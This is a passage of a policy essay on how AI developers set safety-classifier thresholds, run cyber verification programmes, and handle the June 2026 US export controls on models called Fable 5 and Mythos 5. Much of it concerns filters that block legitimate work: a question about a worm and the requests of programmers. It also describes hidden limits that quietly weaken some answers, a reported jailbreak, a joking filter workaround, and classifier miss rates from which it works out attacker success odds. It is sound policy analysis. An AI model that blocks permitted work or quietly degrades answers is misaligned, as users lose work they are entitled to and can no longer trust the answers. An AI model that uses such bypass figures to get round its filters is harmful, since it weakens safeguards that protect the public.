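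An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the company considers whether others could divert an applicant's access or a government could compel it. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. OpenAI's users include defence organisations and law enforcement bodies. The companies may be judging the same applicants differently, or admitting them for different work. The threshold should depend on how likely such an organisation is to misuse the model and how much its defensive work would suffer without it, and a label such as "military" is not a very good guide to either.

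### Who is left out

Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Glasswing's 200 or so members were at most about 0.1% of them. The later programmes are open to more users, but they favour people with an employer and documentation. An independent researcher, however skilled, can get Defense Access but can't apply for Red Team Access. A small testing firm without recognised accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. Students can apply as individuals only if they have a paid plan, identification and security work to describe.

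When a writer for AppSec Santa (2026) asked Claude Code about a worm that was targeting Claude Code, the filters blocked the question and pointed to the verification programme. Anthropic now aims to decide on Defense Access within two days, which is quick for an application but slow for someone whose computer is already infected. Reviews for Red Team Access have a two-week target, and high demand has made them take longer.

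Developers can help some of these people without verifying them if they control the model's output. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk comes from direct access, because an attacker can steer the model. A company can therefore use Mythos to scan its own code and receive a list of flaws and suggested patches, but cannot ask for an exploit. This is less useful to a researcher who wants to study how attacks work. OpenAI has a pilot that combines Daybreak access with training for local governments and water systems, which often lack the staff to use such a tool well.

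Foreign users' access depends partly on US politics. Digit.fyi reported that export controls in June restricted foreign access to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. When Anthropic brought Mythos 5 back, it announced access for a set of US organisations. The US government also takes part in every review for Specialized Access, so an electricity company in another country may need its cooperation to test its own grid with the best tools. Some foreign organisations do have access through Glasswing, whose members come from more than 15 countries and reportedly include NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to Techzine. But attackers and the hospitals they attack can be in any country, so nationality is a poor substitute for evidence about a particular applicant.

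### Privacy and the developer's discretion

Individuals who apply to Anthropic have to show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Approved users give up some confidentiality, because Mythos models require 30 days of data retention by default. A security team's conversations can describe flaws the team hasn't fixed yet, so the stored data would be valuable to an attacker.

Without monitoring, though, the developer might not notice a stolen account until long after the damage is done. As a compromise, Anthropic has proposed running automated checks on data that stays in the customer's own cloud storage. That system wasn't generally available when Anthropic published its current rules, so for now the company makes exceptions for some organisations that were already exempt from data retention. Each exception gives the customer more privacy but leaves Anthropic with less evidence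 of misuse, which is a reason to keep those customers' thresholds stricter or check them more thoroughly at the start.

The developer also gains power over who can do security work well. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. It also requires separate approval for each security product that a customer builds on the programme, while selling its own Mythos-based code scanner. A rival vendor that Anthropic turned down could reasonably wonder whether safety was the only consideration.

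Published criteria make arbitrary decisions harder to hide. Anthropic lists the certificates and public records it accepts, and lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days. OpenAI states that buying its products doesn't guarantee Daybreak access. An applicant can check a rejection against the published criteria, but the company that wrote them still decides whether it applied them fairly.

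## Who should set the threshold, and what should they disclose?

Developers decide how strict their filters are for both the public and verified users, although when a filter misses something, most of the harm falls on people who have never used the model. Handing the whole decision to someone else would create other problems, because choosing a threshold takes both political judgment and detailed knowledge of the classifier. But different bodies could be responsible for different parts of the decision.

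| Question | Example of an answer | Who should answer it |
|---|---|---|
| How much added risk is acceptable? | At most 0.01 percentage points on the yearly chance of an engineered epidemic | Government |
| How much does each harm and benefit count? | $8.75 million for a death, $5 for a few minutes of a professional's time | Government, after hearing from the people affected |
| How much risk does the model add, with and without its filter? | 0.9 points without the filter, 0.045 with it | Independent testers, using data from the developer and the government |
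| Which threshold meets the limit with the least loss to users? | A score of 0.2 on the current classifier | Developer |

### From a risk limit to a threshold

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, discuss rules that state directly how much risk is too much. For example, a rule might cap the increase, in percentage points, in the chance that cybercriminals use an AI system to do a given amount of damage. They call this a risk threshold, but "risk limit" avoids confusion with the classifier's threshold. Developers mostly rely on capability levels instead, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). These levels do not specify how much risk may remain once safeguards are in place.

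In Righetti's scenario, an unfiltered model raises the yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1.05%, an increase of 0.9 percentage points. Suppose a government allows an increase of 0.01 points. If the added risk is proportional to the share of harmful requests that get through, the filter can miss at most 1.1% of them. The filter in the earlier example misses 5%, so the increase would be 0.045 points, four and a half times the limit.

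If the next model would add 1.8 points without a filter, the same limit allows a miss rate of only about 0.6%. Unlike a fixed cap on the miss rate, a risk limit therefore requires a stricter filter as the danger grows, without anyone having to revise the limit.

However, a risk limit doesn't account for the benefit to honest users, which also grows with capability. British nuclear regulation deals with a similar problem by setting two limits, which *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* cites. A yearly risk of death from a plant is unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between the two, the operator has to keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the gain. A government could similarly set a maximum risk for AI developers and require those below it to weigh misses against false alarms.

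The main difficulty is that estimates of AI risk are poor. If the unfiltered model's true effect is between a tenth of Righetti's figure and ten times that figure, the permitted miss rate ranges from 11% down to 0.1%. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies use risk limits to help set their capability levels, but for now base decisions mainly on the capability levels. A year later, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* that it was still unclear which specific limits would be appropriate.

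### Developers, governments, auditors and customers

The case for letting developers set the threshold is that they see the traffic and the scores, can test a new threshold on live requests before it affects anyone, and can respond to a jailbreak within hours. But they can't learn from any of this how much risk strangers should have to bear, and some haven't consulted the public or regulators about it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 0% for such consultation.

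Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set risk limits because governments represent the people who would be harmed. Governments also have classified knowledge of who is planning attacks, so they can improve estimates of both the base rate and the harm from a miss. The main objection is that officials have skewed incentives too. Officials who allowed a model's release may be blamed for an attack, but nobody will blame them if a strict threshold delays a treatment by a year, so a regulator with full control of the threshold could easily make it too strict.

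Independent auditors are best placed to measure a filter's errors, because they don't gain from a flattering result. To be 90% confident that a filter misses less than 1.1% of attacks, an auditor needs about 210 independent tests without a miss, which is feasible. But an auditor who depends on the developer for future work has a reason to be lenient. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that badly designed rules about which companies need audits could encourage auditors to "churn out" low-quality ones. Auditors also have no special authority to decide how many biology questions it is worth blocking to prevent one missed attack.

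Customers know their own users best, but strangers bear the harm when a customer sets a filter for a dangerous subject too loosely. The government and the developer could set a minimum strictness for these filters, which customers could raise but not lower. For example, a school might block more chemistry questions than a university, but neither could unblock help with nerve agents.

### How competition distorts the choice

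A developer bears only part of the loss from each mistake, so its own best threshold can differ from society's. If it bears a share *b* of the loss from a false alarm and a share *h* of the loss from a miss, its preferred threshold is

bB / (bB + hH)

In the running example, B = 1 and H = 999, so the threshold should be 0.1%. Suppose the developer bears 10% of the loss from a false alarm, through annoyed customers, and 1% of the loss from a miss, through lawsuits and a damaged reputation. Its preferred threshold is then 0.1/(0.1 + 9.99), or about 1%, which is ten times too loose.

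Competition can widen this gap. When a good rival exists, more blocked customers cancel their subscriptions and switch. If that raises the developer's average loss per false alarm from 0.1 to 0.5, its preferred threshold rises to almost 5%. If attackers and honest users can switch to the rival equally easily, the best threshold for society is still 0.1%.

Lawsuits can't fully correct this for the worst disasters. The epidemic Righetti considers would kill 2.5 million people, a loss of about $22 trillion at the value he gives each death. A company worth $1 trillion would be bankrupt after paying less than a twentieth of that. A government could instead have testers estimate the risk that remains after a developer's filters are applied, and charge the developer for that risk each year. If an unfiltered model would do $100 billion of expected harm a year, a developer whose filter misses 5% of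 that harm would pay $5 billion, which would give it a strong incentive to improve the filter.

Competition can also make filters too strict. If telling a crude joke does as much harm as wrongly refusing a harmless one, the best threshold is 50%. But if a screenshot of the crude joke would cost the developer 9.9 in lost business customers, and a wrongful refusal would cost it only 0.1, the developer will prefer a threshold of 1%. A developer can therefore filter jokes too strictly even while its weapons filter is too lenient.

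A developer may profit when its classifier wrongly blocks competitors. Filters that stop people from using a model to build other AI models therefore need more outside scrutiny than most.

### The export controls of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5's launch, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter that stopped Anthropic from deciding for itself who could use the model. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence before it could give any foreign person access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The requirement applied worldwide, including to Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

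The government acted on the bypass that Amazon's researchers had reported and a similar claim by another security researcher. According to CyberScoop, the administration reasoned that if Americans could get past the safeguards, foreign adversaries could too.

Anthropic objected the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The government's letter did not detail the security concern, and officials had described only a narrow jailbreak that essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic argued that applying this standard to every company would halt nearly all new releases. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

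The Commerce Department used a new legal basis. It relied partly on its power to control exports that might reach foreign military intelligence, including in China and Russia, but required a licence for every foreign person in every country. It also treated using a model over the internet as an export, contrary to three of its own published opinions on remote access to software. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted that the government hadn't published the order. On 18 June, the Office of Rep. Liccardo wrote to Lutnick in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) that the action raised important questions for the rest of the US AI industry.

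On 26 June, a second letter from Lutnick let selected partners use Mythos 5 again. Fable 5 stayed offline despite having stronger safeguards. The government controlled the risk by choosing the users, which works for a small group of known organisations but not for a product open to anyone. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, supported extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers", according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*.

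The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic retrained its classifier to block the reported technique. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, had tested both the original and updated safeguards. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If so, CAISI's tests don't explain why the government considered the original safeguards inadequate. CAISI may not be free to give its own account. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, officials had reportedly told it earlier in June to stop publishing its evaluations.

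In his letter lifting the controls, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and address them, work with the government on standards and future releases, and report malicious activity. Anthropic separately promised to give government testers early access to its safeguards as well as its models, and to let them test new safeguards built in response to jailbreaks.

### Did the government set an operating point?

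While Fable 5 was offline, the order had the same effect as a threshold of zero. The government's influence on the relaunched filter is less clear, because its published terms include no miss rate or false alarm rate. Still, Anthropic accepted more false alarms to block a technique that it said gave attackers nothing new, and it seems unlikely to have done so without government pressure. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, Lutnick said the government had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. The government therefore appears to have made the filter stricter without setting a numerical threshold.

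Officials also appear to have based the decision on only one kind of error. They had a report of something the filter had missed, but there is no sign that they asked how many programmers a stricter filter would block. In Mercor's later tests, the relaunched filter hindered programmers considerably.

mtslive gives the government some benefit of the doubt. It had urgent information from Amazon, which had more reason to favour Anthropic than to harm it, and the ban lasted less than three weeks. A short pause can be sensible when officials don't yet know how serious a jailbreak is, because they can reverse a pause but not an attack. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who has advised on international export controls, told CyberScoop that restricting all foreign sales was "heavy handed" and "misguided".

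The government could have acted just as fast with an order that expired after a week unless the government produced further evidence. If the order had also specified a test the safeguards had to pass, Anthropic would have known what to fix, and outsiders could have judged whether the requirement was reasonable.

### What current rules require

The main rules in Europe and the United States leave nearly all the numbers to developers or to standards that the public can't see.

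| Rule | Legal force | What it asks for | Who sets the numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, but a recognised way to comply with the EU's AI Act | Measurable limits on risk, and safeguards that withstand jailbreaks | Each developer |
| California's SB 53 | Binding on the largest developers | A published safety framework, which the developer must follow | Each developer |
| US executive order of 2 June 2026 | Voluntary for developers | Early government access to models with advanced hacking ability | The National Security Agency (NSA), using classified tests |
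| White House accord of September 2026 | Voluntary | Internal controls, monitoring, outside audits and board oversight | Each developer |

The EU Code comes closest to the approach that Koessler and colleagues describe. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), Measure 4.1 of the Code commits developers to setting clear, measurable limits for each major risk and explaining how those limits guide their decisions. It doesn't set a maximum miss rate or false alarm rate, so a developer could meet the measure with a risk limit that most Europeans would consider far too high.

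California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish how they assess dangerous capabilities and the adequacy of their safeguards, but it doesn't set error rates. The state can fine them up to $1 million for breaking their own framework, so if a developer wrote a maximum miss rate into its framework, California could enforce it. That could make developers' promises more credible, but it also gives them a reason to keep those promises vague.

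The executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) concerns capability levels rather than filters. The director of the NSA decides how good at hacking a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can then volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The order states that nothing in the section setting out this process authorises compulsory licences for new models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department instead used export law to impose a licence requirement on Anthropic.

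Six companies signed the accord with President Trump on 29 September. *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (Free Press Journal, 2026) describes its four layers as controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight, with possible legislation later. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) calls it voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of its terms as "police yourselves". None of these articles mentions a maximum error rate.

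Adding a maximum miss rate to these rules would achieve little unless they also specified the test. A filter could miss 1% of plainly worded requests and half of disguised ones, so a developer could improve its score by choosing easier examples. An outside body should therefore write the test and keep the examples secret, so that developers can't train their classifiers on them. The test would also have to include harmless requests, because otherwise a filter could get a perfect score by blocking everything.

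### Fable 5's hidden limits

Rules and audits are of little use if nobody outside the company knows a safeguard exists. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it planned to limit the model's help with developing advanced AI models without telling the affected users. The model would appear to answer normally, but Anthropic might have made the answer less useful by altering the user's prompt, the model's internal activity or a small part of its weights. Mowshowitz quotes the system card's estimate that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

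Anthropic had disclosed the policy in a 319-page document, but users couldn't tell when it applied to them. After a furious reaction, the company announced within 48 hours that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and that software developers would get a reason for each refusal.

Anthropic had a real reason for secrecy, because every visible block helps attackers work out what the filter detects. Mowshowitz gives the example of a user who joked that Fable 5 would help with his research as long as he wrote "for safety reasons" every six words. Attackers learn less from a hidden safeguard, so it can cover a narrower range of requests and affect fewer honest users. Anthropic said it chose hidden safeguards so that it could release the model quickly with very few false positives.

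Mowshowitz replies that hidden safeguards mostly harm users whose requests they never change, because anyone who gets a strange answer about machine learning may wonder whether Anthropic sabotaged it. He thinks visible fallbacks on 0.3% of requests would be less disruptive than hidden limits on 0.03%, if the hidden limits make users worry about 3% of requests.

At those rates, 10 million requests would produce either 30,000 visible fallbacks, or 3,000 hidden interventions and 300,000 requests whose users are worried. If a hidden intervention does as much damage as a visible fallback, secrecy does more damage overall when each worry does more than 9% as much damage as a fallback. The break-even point is probably lower, because a user who sees a fallback can try another model, but one who unknowingly gets a weakened answer may waste a week on it.

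Secrecy also makes false alarms harder to count. Users can't report wrongful interventions they don't know about, so Anthropic would have had to find nearly all of them itself. This is especially worrying for a filter whose false alarms could slow the company's competitors.

Anthropic called its original choice "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. It also warned that visible safeguards are easier to work around, so keeping them robust would mean more false positives until the classifiers improved, but it didn't say how many more. Users who accept more false positives in exchange for knowing the rules still need that figure to judge whether Anthropic is reducing them.

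### What developers could publish

Developers can describe what a filter covers without explaining how it detects a request. After the June episode, Anthropic published the four categories it uses for cyber requests, from prohibited to benign. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) lists the activities in each. Security teams can use this information to tell whether their work is likely to be blocked, and an attacker learns little from it that a few test requests wouldn't reveal.

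Most of the figures that outsiders need are about equally safe to publish.

| Figure | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Share of live requests blocked, by subject | Which fields bear most of the false alarms |
| Share of a random sample of blocked requests that reviewers judge harmless | Roughly how many blocks are mistakes |
| Miss rates of the old and new filters on the same secret test | Whether a looser filter also helps attackers |
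| Time and money that testers needed to find a jailbreak | How well the filter resists people who keep trying |
| Whether an update changed the threshold, the scope or the classifier | Why the number of blocks rose or fell |
| The cost ratio behind the threshold | How many false alarms the developer would accept to prevent one miss |

A developer should keep its test questions, individual scores and unfixed jailbreaks private. Detailed miss rates can also help attackers. Iris, for example, caught 81.5% of biological weapons requests but only 61.1% of chemical ones. If attempts are independent, an attacker who makes five has about a 64% chance of getting at least one biological request through and a 91% chance with a chemical one. An attacker who would accept either weapon could use these figures to choose between them. Developers could give such breakdowns to auditors and governments and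 publish only the overall rate.

Outsiders also need a way to check what a developer publishes. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research institute Simula, found that outsiders couldn't reproduce several of the strongest test results in the system card, partly because the tests depended on Anthropic's internal tools. Simula noted that this is common in the industry and that Anthropic disclosed more about some of its comparisons than OpenAI or Google did. An auditor with access to the logs could draw its own sample of blocked requests, run the secret test on both versions of the filter and check the published rates without revealing any user's conversation.
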